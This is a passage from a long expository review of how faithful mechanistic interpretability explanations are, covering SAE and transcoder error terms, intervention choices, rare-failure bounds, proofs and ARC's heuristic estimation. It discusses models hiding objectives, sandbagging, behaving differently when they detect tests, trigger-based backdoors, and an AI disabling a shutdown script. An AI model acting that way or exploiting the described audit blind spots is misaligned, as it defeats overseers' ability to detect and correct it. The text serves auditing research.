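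In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Lucius Bushnaq gave an example of how this could mislead researchers. The first half of a hypothetical animal-drawing network turns a request into fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the second half draws an animal from them. An SAE trained on the second half might find a feature for "giraffe" and another for "elephant", though that half uses neither concept. If someone set the variables to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one. The SAE would have no unicorn feature, so part of the unicorn could end up in the error term even though the network was drawing it in the usual way.

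Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that this is less of a problem for language models, which do a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. Features for a task would then be inactive most of the time, as an SAE requires, even if many of them were active together during that task. Sam Marks added that when his group trained SAEs on a small language model with random weights, most of the features made no sense, which suggests that SAEs learn more than patterns in the data. These replies make SAE features more credible but don't show that the features capture every variable the network uses.

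### Small components with large effects

Even a small remainder can matter a great deal, because the variance along a direction is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. In work reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) identified the part of a concept's representation to which the model's output was most sensitive. That part held only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the matching part of another concept while the model was naming members of a category, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped everything else instead, it appeared there in only 5%.

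A direction can also account for much of the variance in a model's activations and have almost no effect on its behavior. Braun and colleagues found that an SAE used 593 features to represent the direction with the most variance at one point in a model. That direction had no effect on the model's behavior after the first position in the text.

*ReSAE* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for whole dictionaries. In Pythia-1.4B, its SAEs explained less of the variance than standard ones but preserved more of the model's performance when researchers replaced several layers at once.

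These findings mean that researchers can't dismiss a remainder just because it is only 7% of the variance. They don't show that an SAE's error term contains an especially influential component. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether SAEs miss the part they identified, and Shi and colleagues found no replication of their result.

### Error nodes in circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the unexplained part through a model's computation. They built a replacement model from features people can interpret, using a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles an SAE but learns to predict the output of the components that work on a single position in the text. The features replace those components, while the attention heads stay as they were. Each feature reads the internal state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer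 and every later one.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token (a word or word fragment) matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts included only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on easier text.

Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a local replacement model, used to study a single prompt, that adds the transcoder's reconstruction error back in. Its output then matches the original model's exactly, but the match doesn't measure how much the features explain, because the error supplies whatever they miss.

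The result is a graph of how features influence one another and the output. It represents the added errors as error nodes, which influence later features but have no inputs of their own (Ameisen et al.).

The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model's transcoder and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which had 30 million features. Yet 39% of the influence on the 18-layer model's output, traced back through the graph, began at error nodes, and 61% began at the words of the prompt. The influence from error nodes accumulates with each step back. About 80% of the influence on a typical node came from sources other than error nodes, and an average path had 2.3 steps. Raising 0.8 to the power of 2.3 gives roughly 0.6, which leaves about 40% of the influence starting at error nodes.

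Besides what the error nodes represent, the graphs leave out how attention patterns are formed, because the local replacement model copies those patterns from the original model. Attention patterns determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph mostly showed that it chose B because of a feature that was active on option B. It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. That step depended on attention, so the missing part was clearly a mechanism rather than noise.

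A more worrying example for safety was a request for password-stealing software, with the letters partly scrambled. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This didn't surprise them, since the transcoder's training data contained little text like it. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text because it is unlike the text used in training.

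In a companion report, Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they acknowledged that this was hard to measure precisely. The other three-quarters can't all count as evidence of hidden mechanisms, because some of the graphs may have been too complicated to follow. Shi and colleagues still used these 2025 coverage figures in their September 2026 survey.

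The evidence so far suggests that the remainder is not all noise. Some of it consists of features that a larger or better-trained dictionary would find, and some of what circuit tracing omits is computation that the model's answer depends on. None of these studies found a hidden objective in the remainder, but none tested for one. The part that linear regression can't predict could plausibly be noise, but it may instead have structure that SAEs can't represent.

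### Comparing the remainder with matched noise

Researchers can test whether the unexplained part is noise by removing it and checking whether this harms the model's performance more than adding random noise of the same size. In an early version of this test, described by Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee replaced a model's internal states with their SAE reconstructions and found that this raised the loss more than random changes of equal size. That looked like evidence that the errors removed something important.

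But most random directions have little to do with what the network represents. When later researchers instead compared SAE errors with changes of the same size in the direction from one real internal state to another, the errors were no more harmful. Engels and colleagues likewise found that both parts of the error raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

These results favour the noise reading, but only for average loss. A test for safety would measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses 95 out of 100 such requests. If it refused 93 with realistic noise added but only 60 with the remainder removed, the remainder would contain something that refusal depends on. If it refused 93 in both cases, the remainder would look like noise, at least for those requests.

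If removing the remainder damaged the model's performance, that alone wouldn't prove that the remainder contains a mechanism. Delisle and Tan found that removing a single SAE feature from GPT-2 could make its predictions much worse, mostly because other features no longer had anything to cancel out. Removing the remainder could upset a similar balance even if it contained no mechanism. A stronger test would be to move the remainder from the scrambled request into a harmless one. If the model then refused, but didn't refuse when given remainders from other harmless requests, it would be hard to call the remainder noise.

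Researchers could run the same comparison on a model with a planted hidden objective, using prompts on which the objective affects its behaviour. With an ordinary model, they don't know which prompts would activate a hidden objective. If an objective stays inactive on every prompt they try, removing the remainder may have no more effect than matched noise, even if the remainder contains the objective.

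## Which inputs and interventions a test must cover

A faithfulness score depends on which inputs researchers test and which changes they make inside the network. A hidden objective may stay inactive on the prompts they try, so the choice of tests limits what they can learn from the score.

Whole-distribution evaluation tests an explanation on a broad sample of the text a model might process, such as the web text used for Greenblatt's 99% bar. Most research on circuits uses task-restricted evaluation, which tests an explanation only on inputs from one chosen task.

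### Why researchers restrict their tests

One of the most studied tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names.

If a test uses only sentences in which one name is repeated and another occurs once, there is a clear hypothesis that some circuit picks out the name that occurs once. A program can also generate counterfactual inputs without manual labeling. It can exchange the two names, which changes the right answer, or insert three different names so that there is no right answer. With a random web page, it is much harder to decide what to change or what the explanation predicts.

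But a test can reveal only what varies in its data. As the translation example showed, it can't distinguish two features that always occur together. A feature that never varies is just as hard to test. Every IOI sentence calls for a name, so whatever makes the model produce a name does the same thing each time. Swapping that part of the model's state between sentences changes nothing, and researchers can leave it out of the circuit without lowering the score.

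This could matter a great deal in a safety test. Suppose auditors want to explain when an assistant refuses requests, but the assistant recognises all their prompts as tests. That recognition then has the same effect on every input, so swaps between those inputs can't reveal it. The explanation could score 100% and still be wrong about how the assistant treats real users.

A model may use different circuits for inputs that a person would call the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement and found that the model used different circuits for sentences built from different templates. These circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap. A circuit that researchers find with one template may therefore be the wrong explanation for how the model handles another.

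### Sorting inputs by whether an explanation holds

An average over the test data doesn't show which inputs the explanation gets wrong. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort the inputs to find out. As in the 2021 study of sentence pairs, they link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted result, then look for the largest group in which every input is linked to every other.

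Finding the largest such group takes too long when there are many inputs, so the program starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and adds others one at a time. It stops when fewer than 98% of the pairs in the group would be linked. After it has found one or more groups, it puts the remaining inputs in a leftover group. Li and colleagues then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either human-written labels or SAE features.

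Their simplest example is a version of GPT-2 small trained on a logic task. It receives six symbols and should answer True if at least one of these conditions holds:

- P: the third symbol differs from the fifth, and the first differs from the sixth.
- Q: the second symbol is the same as the fourth.

The network was right 99.7% of the time. Li and colleagues deliberately began with an oversimplified explanation that had a single variable for the final answer. At an early location in the network, this explanation had an IIA of about 0.78. From that number alone, the location might have held a noisy copy of the answer.

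The graph pointed to something more specific. In the largest group, P was nearly always False, so the answer depended only on Q. A separate search confirmed that the location tracks Q. If it holds exactly Q, there are four kinds of swap:

| P on the base input | P on the source input | Explanation predicts | Network answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Q on the source | Q on the source |
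| True | True | True | True |
| False | True | True | Q on the source |
| True | False | Q on the source | True |

The explanation is wrong in the bottom two rows whenever Q is False on the source. If each of the three comparisons is true half the time, independently of the others, this happens in 3 of every 16 swaps, which would give an IIA of 81%, close to the measured figure.

So the location holds the answer only when P is False. Swaps between two inputs on which P is True still pass, because the network then answers True whatever the location holds. As expected, Li and colleagues report high IIA within both groups and low IIA between them. A high score within a group is not enough, since the explanation may pass only because no swap within that group could have exposed its mistake.

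They used the split to improve the explanation by adding P as a variable and repeating the procedure, and found that P breaks down into its two comparisons. This recovered the whole formula, including the order in which the network combines its parts.

In another test, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about who filled one of the containers. The explanation being tested was that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, and the explanation did badly on questions about the middle statements. Among new prompts that a classifier picked out for the well-explained group, IIA was 90% when the classifier used position alone and 98% when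 it used SAE features.

They also looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state that holds the language spoken in a city. The IIA was only 14.3%, but the graph contained one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. These scores are much weaker evidence than the same 98% in the test with containers. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so the explanation predicts no change, whereas many swaps within the container group should change the answer.

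The 98% threshold also allows a serious failure, because a group could meet it even if every swap involving one of its inputs fails. Li and colleagues allow some pairs to fail so that a few stray errors don't break up a large group. But a group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and each input belongs to 99 of them, which is exactly the 2% allowed to fail.

A bigger problem for safety is that the method starts by discarding every input the model answers wrongly. This separates mistakes in the explanation from the model's inability to do the task. But wrong answers may be the only sign of a hidden trigger or deliberate underperformance. In the earlier example of a threshold network that reverses its answer whenever a third number is 7,431, the filter would remove every input with that third number. The classifier would have no such inputs to learn from, yet it would still assign any new one to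 an existing group.

Researchers could keep these inputs. An interchange intervention compares the network with the explanation, so the explanation can correctly predict a wrong answer.

### How the intervention changes the score

The choice of intervention can matter as much as the choice of inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a well-known indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small. The researchers who discovered the circuit had replaced all activations outside it with averages over similar sentences. Under this intervention, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

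The score rose when Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead of whole components, and in one version the median was well over 100%. It tended to fall when they used values from another sentence instead of averages, or replaced activations at every word instead of only at the positions the circuit specified. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

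The score even depended on whether the results were averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one sentence and 1 point on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5 points, so the circuit scores 100%. If we calculate the percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

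The scores also varied widely between sentences. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but failed to match it on many sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend testing the worst case as well as the average.

Much of the variation arises because different interventions remove different information. Setting a component to zero removes everything it contributes, while giving it a value from another IOI sentence removes only what differs between the sentences. If researchers set everything outside a circuit to zero, the circuit must therefore include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name. It doesn't need that mechanism if they use values from other IOI sentences instead.

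Miller and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer built from a known program that calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. That connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, but not when its value is replaced with the one from another input. Three algorithms for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but they made none once the researchers ran them on connections and compared their results with the circuit for the type of ablation each used.

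Setting a part to zero can also make it look unimportant when it isn't. Redwood Research describes a network with a backup that takes over when another part is missing. Performance therefore holds up when researchers set that other part to zero, but falls when they give it a value from a random input, because the backup stays idle.

Several later papers check whether their results depend on the replacement method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components in GPT-2 small and reports results under four kinds of replacement. Its scores ranged from 0.941 to 0.974, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.603 to 0.753 when removing one component at a time. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments using averages as well as zeros as replacements, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests how much its reported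 effects depend on the replacement.

Repeating a test with different replacement values can overturn a finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits seemed to work slightly better on the kind of input used to find them, which might have meant that the model had specialised circuits. This advantage appeared in every model when the replacement values came from other inputs. It vanished when the values were zeros, and was no longer statistically significant in any model when they were averages. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the replacement values.

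Researchers still often choose the easier test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that safety guarantees need a procedure for checking that an explanation is faithful, but it tests its own circuits with average replacements. Meeting even one of the conditions in causal scrubbing had proved much harder in early experiments. The paper calls its circuits "by no means maximally faithful" and expresses hope that future work will reach full causal scrubbing.

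### Stating which tests a score represents

If no single intervention is correct for every purpose, authors can at least state which ones their score covers. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Amir Asiaee writes the score as an average over two declared populations:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is the score on one test, from 0 to 1. If Y is 1 when the explanation predicts the network's output and 0 otherwise, θ is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Changing D or Π changes the claim.

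His main example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each explanation is a smaller network that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test takes two images, swaps each kept unit's value between them with a fixed probability, and checks whether the original and smaller networks still agree. A probability of 10% swaps about 26 units, and 50% swaps about 128.

| How the smaller network was made | IIA with 10% swaps | IIA with 50% swaps |
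|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging units | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keeping random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

Both columns describe the same explanations. Someone who reads only "99% faithful" could easily assume the claim covers large changes to the network. But swapping half the units may create mixtures of two digits that never arise in ordinary use, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the better guide to normal behaviour. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions.

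Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the score seems good enough, which makes an ordinary confidence interval misleading. He therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. With a simple formula at 95% confidence, the margin after 5,000 tests is about 1.9 percentage points if the number of tests is fixed beforehand, and 4.6 if the researcher may stop at any time. A formula that accounts for how much the results vary can need far fewer tests. For the best explanation in the table, it established an IIA of at least 90% with 10% swaps after 64 tests, while the simple formula needed 1,141.

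Auditors usually want to spend more time on tests that an explanation is likely to fail. If they just averaged the results, the score would look too low, so Asiaee gives each result the weight

w = Π(I) / q(I)

where q(I) is the probability of choosing that intervention in the new sample. Suppose an explanation always fails on a type of intervention that makes up 1% of Π, and never fails otherwise. An auditor draws 30% of the tests only from that type and the other 70% from Π as usual. The failing type then makes up 30.7% of the tests, but each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.307. The weighted failure rate is still 1%, and the auditor has seen about 30 times as many failures.

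The advantage was smaller in his experiments. To show that one explanation had an IIA below 70%, ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 tests, and sampling that learned from earlier failures needed 118. But that explanation failed on nearly half of all tests, so failures were easy to find. To show that a different explanation had an IIA of at least 90%, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests, and sampling that learned from failures needed 3,800.

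Asiaee also tested IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. He ran the model on sentences with altered names, restored selected attention heads to their state on the original sentence, and measured how much of the preference for the right name returned. Restoring circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered 96–97% of the preference on average. About 100 tests were enough to establish that each circuit recovered at least 90%. Establishing 95% took 357 tests for the 13-head circuit and 1,545 for a 7-head circuit.

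These results don't contradict the earlier 87%, because they support a different claim. Miller and colleagues point out that restoring a circuit in this way lets information from the original sentence pass through connections outside the circuit. The three-head circuit's 96% therefore doesn't show that those heads could do the task without the others. Asiaee also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, so his average wouldn't show the kind of overshooting that Miller and colleagues found.

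He says that his method makes an estimate reliable but doesn't show that the explanation has identified the right mechanism. The method also certifies an average, which very rare failures hardly affect.

### Explanations that fail on new kinds of input

Even a precise score on one population of inputs may not apply to another. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The transformers were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

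The researchers then simplified an attention head by keeping only the directions along which its internal states varied most in the training data. With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Their analysis suggests that the simplified model kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer details the original needed.

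Another simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. This version closely matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore make the original look either less or more capable on new inputs than it is.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one head, the model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages it hadn't seen. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear gap. The models were still small, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time. Using more varied data to build the simplification might reduce the gaps.

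Later researchers have used changes in a circuit to predict where a model will fail. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found that a model's ability to handle longer or differently structured problems depends on how consistently it uses the same circuit. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) began with the circuit for the format in which a model did arithmetic best. When that circuit didn't carry over to a format that used words, neither did the ability. The method predicted failure more confidently than success, so finding that a circuit carries over is weaker evidence than finding that it doesn't.

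*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method meant to make a circuit less dependent on the test data. The method repeats the search on many reduced versions of a dataset, then certifies that a component belongs in the circuit, certifies that it doesn't, or leaves it undecided. A certified decision stays the same when a limited number of examples are added, removed or replaced. This protects against quirks of a particular dataset, but covering a situation the dataset left out might take far more changes than the guarantee allows.

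The same gap affects searches for deception in simplified models. Barez and colleagues ask whether finding no "deception circuits" in a simplified copy would show that the original model is safe. The results of Friedman and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would, since a copy can match the original on every test prompt but differ in the unusual situation where deception would occur.

### What would count as adequate coverage

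Greenblatt and Shlegeris have little reason to accept a test on one task, because they worry about mechanisms that the task may never use. Their position calls for nearly complete recovery on text as varied as the model's training data, with swaps as demanding as those in causal scrubbing. Even such text may contain few of the opportunities a scheming model would wait for.

People who accept approximate explanations can work with a narrower range of inputs if authors define it properly. They would want results for several kinds of intervention and a list of the groups of inputs where the explanation fails. For a safety decision, the tests should also include inputs the model gets wrong. Developers would still need to recognise when new inputs fall outside the tested range. This is much harder than the classifier's task in the container test, where it reached 98% on prompts built from the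 same template as its training examples.

For people who judge explanations by what an audit finds, what a test must cover depends on the conclusion. To explain why Gemini disabled a shutdown script, Nanda's team needed prompts about shutdown and a changed prompt that could have proved them wrong, but they didn't need to test the explanation on web text. To conclude that a model has no hidden objective, auditors would need prompts that would activate one if it existed, and would have to choose those prompts without knowing what the objective was.

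## Whether rare failures can be bounded

If auditors can't choose the prompts that would activate a hidden objective, they could try to show that the model fails very rarely on any prompt. A strict standard might require a bound on the failure rate, but that only makes sense if someone can produce one.

### Bounds from testing

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and testers run it on n random inputs. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand such tests give a bound of about 1 in 3,300, and a bound of 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

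Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, a model that answers 10 million queries a day would fail ten times a day. To show that it fails less than once a year on average, testers would need about 11 billion tests without a failure, which is about as many queries as the model answers in three years.

The bound also holds only for the distribution the tests came from. A trigger phrase that is rare in the tests may become common once people learn of it. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, no number of tests will show how often it fails with real users. The guarantees in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* have the same limit, because they also come from random sampling.

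### Proofs about small networks

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small networks to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Each network was a one-layer transformer with a single attention head, trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The 151 networks they trained were right on an average of 99.92% of all possible inputs.

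They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. They also showed that when such a network is right on certain simple sequences, it must be right on more varied ones. To cover (5, 20, 33, 12), for example, they only need to check sequences in which 33 is the largest number, 12 comes last, and at most one other number appears, either 5 or 20. They can therefore skip most of the 16.8 million inputs.

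| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Only two numbers at a time | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with a crude limit on the error from simplifying one part | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

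The shorter proofs use more of the explanation but prove less. Causal scrubbing takes the parts of the model that an explanation leaves out and gives them values from random inputs, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst possible values.

Suppose one part of a network adds a number y, between 0 and 10, to a total and another part subtracts the same y. Together they always contribute 0. A proof that treats the parts separately has to allow for the first adding 0 while the second subtracts 10, although no value of y does both. Gross and colleagues used their knowledge of which parts vary together to rule out some impossible combinations like this one, which raised the accuracy they could prove from 34.9% to 70.2%.

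Small errors also add up. If 100 parts of a network each have an unexplained error of up to 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total error of 1. If the errors were independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the total would usually be around 0.1 or less. In one of their proofs, Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices that the network multiplies together. The worst-case error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof established almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem would be worse in networks with many layers.

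These proofs do test faithfulness strictly. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same kind, they could generally prove more about the networks that their simplification fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach for assessing any explanation of a network's mechanism, regardless of how researchers found it. A bad explanation can't get a high score by luck, because the proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation omits.

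But the proofs only bound average accuracy. The 95.3% proof allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers, while the typical network gives about 13,000, and it doesn't show which inputs produce them. A proof also needs a formal definition of failure, which is easy to give for picking the largest number, but nobody has one for deceiving a user.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that a circuit stays close to the full network throughout a region of inputs. They start with a few images and allow every pixel to change by a small amount. The region contains infinitely many images, so no amount of testing could cover it.

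A verification program checks the claim by giving the circuit and the full network the same image and calculating how far apart their outputs could get anywhere in the region. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, removing each only if the program can prove that the outputs will stay within a set limit of each other.

The table compares this with a search that checks only sampled images. It shows how many of the circuits from that search stayed within the limit throughout the region, and how long each search took.

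| Image task | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Time with sampling | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

A circuit can pass every test on sampled images and still fail after a tiny change to one of them. The circuits from the search with proof all withstood such changes, and they were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged about 16 neurons instead of 13.

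Hadad and colleagues also proved claims about interventions. They let everything outside a circuit take any values it could have on images in the region, rather than setting it to zero or to an average. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test, depending on the task and the method.

The networks were small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions, and the circuits had about 5 to 66 neurons or filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models. The regions are also small. A proof about slightly altered pictures of a stop sign doesn't cover a sign the researchers didn't include. A similar proof for a language model wouldn't cover a trigger phrase, because the phrase isn't a slight alteration of some tested text. A proof that a circuit matches a network also doesn't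 show that the network behaves well.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the main obstacle is proving a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians have no reason to expect any other share.

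ARC wants to use the same reasoning on networks. A heuristic explanation assumes there is no structure except where someone has pointed it out, and gives a best guess on that basis. In the example of the 100 small errors, it would treat the errors as independent and estimate a total of about 0.1, unless someone showed that they tend to go in the same direction. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the networks that pick the largest number, and the explanation's estimates were much closer to the networks' real accuracy than the proved limits were.

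The drawback is that the conclusion can be wrong. A hidden objective is structure that nobody has pointed out, so the default assumption would not account for it. ARC hopes to address this by searching for structure so thoroughly that little of importance remains unfound.

It therefore needs a way to tell when an explanation is good enough, and proposes surprise accounting. This measures, in bits, how much luck an explanation still requires:

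total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each True or False. It outputs True for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each True is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. Knowing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each True to about 0.415 bits, because an OR gate outputs True for three-quarters of random inputs.

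| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half always computes the opposite of the other, so at least one must be True. ARC built the circuit this way and knows there is nothing more to find.

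Unlike a percentage of loss recovered, this measure counts an explanation's complexity against it. A researcher can't improve the total by adding a long list of exceptions unless the list removes more surprise than it adds. The measure could also suggest when to stop looking, because there is no reason to expect a better explanation once the total matches the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. But ARC demonstrated it on a circuit with a few dozen gates, and nobody has calculated the total for a large language model.

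### Estimating very rare events

One use for such explanations is low probability estimation, or estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in a sample. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a program that classifies each output as catastrophic or not. Suppose it classifies an output as catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophic output is then 1 in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million in total.

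This depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. *Low Probability Estimation* by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts, independence implies that all three occur together in about 8 of every trillion. But unkind prompts may tend to be untrue. If a prompt with one of the properties had a 10% chance of having the other two, all three would occur together in 2 of every 100,000 prompts, 2.5 million times as often. That correlation comes from what people write, so nobody can find it by studying only the model.

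ARC's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reports that methods using the model's internals did better than ordinary sampling, but that the method that assumes independence did worse than importance sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output, tests more of them, and gives each result less weight to correct for the extra testing. Matolcsi considers the experiment worthwhile but calls it a negative result for ARC's approach. Importance sampling is least useful when the search can't find any input that leads to the output, which is the case auditors worry about most.

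Even a perfect estimate might not help with a deliberately chosen trigger. Matolcsi describes an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody has yet factored. Prompts written today would almost never contain these factors, so the estimated risk would be close to zero until somebody found them. ARC acknowledges the problem and thinks solving it would require a more sophisticated version of the method, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

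### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal, which was to do at least as well as sampling without relying on samples. The matching sampling principle is its conjecture that this is always possible. For any network design, there should be a mechanistic estimator, a program that works out the network's average output from its weights. Given the time to run the network on about 1/ε² inputs, the estimator should satisfy

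(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output)

on average over many questions about the network. The right-hand side is the error that sampling would have with the same amount of computing. The estimator may also use an explanation of the network's structure, roughly as long as the list of weights or shorter. ARC requires it to answer randomly chosen questions because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

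ARC's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, states the principle that a mechanistic estimator should perform at least as well as sampling, on average across random networks of any given design and at any level of precision. A trained network is far from random, so the estimator would also need advice about what the network has learned.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. The overview illustrates this with the problem of finding the average score of all whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion). A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 6 (2 × 3) scores +1 and 12 (2 × 2 × 3) scores −1.

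Suppose we check 1,000 of them at random, and 520 score +1 while 480 score −1. The scores add up to 40.

- The sample average is 40/1,000, or 0.04. It assumes that the numbers we haven't checked are like the ones we have.
- The mechanistic estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. It starts from the assumption that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that one number's score says nothing about another's. The 1,000 scores we know count in full, and every other number counts as 0.

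Here the mechanistic estimate is much more accurate, because the true average is very close to 0 and the 0.04 came from chance. Mathematicians have proved that the two scores are about equally common. The other assumption is unproven, though it would follow from the Riemann Hypothesis, which is also unproven.

The same rule can also give a terrible estimate. Suppose a network outputs 1 on every possible input, but everything we know about its structure suggests an average of 0. After we check 100 of the 2³⁰ inputs and get 1 each time, the sample average is correctly 1, while the mechanistic estimate is 100/2³⁰, or almost 0. ARC believes there must be a short explanation of why the network always outputs 1, and that the estimate would become accurate once the estimator had that explanation.

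Mechanistic estimates are attractive for safety because they don't extrapolate from good behavior in tests unless something in the weights explains why the model would behave well on other inputs too. A sample average, by contrast, treats good behavior in 100 tests as evidence about every other input, including any that might trigger misbehavior.

### Results for random networks

ARC has results for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks that pass numbers through a series of layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of networks with random weights when the inputs follow a bell curve, without running the network on any input. The method starts with a description of how the inputs vary, works out how the numbers in the next layer must vary, including some of the ways they vary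 together, and repeats this up to the output.

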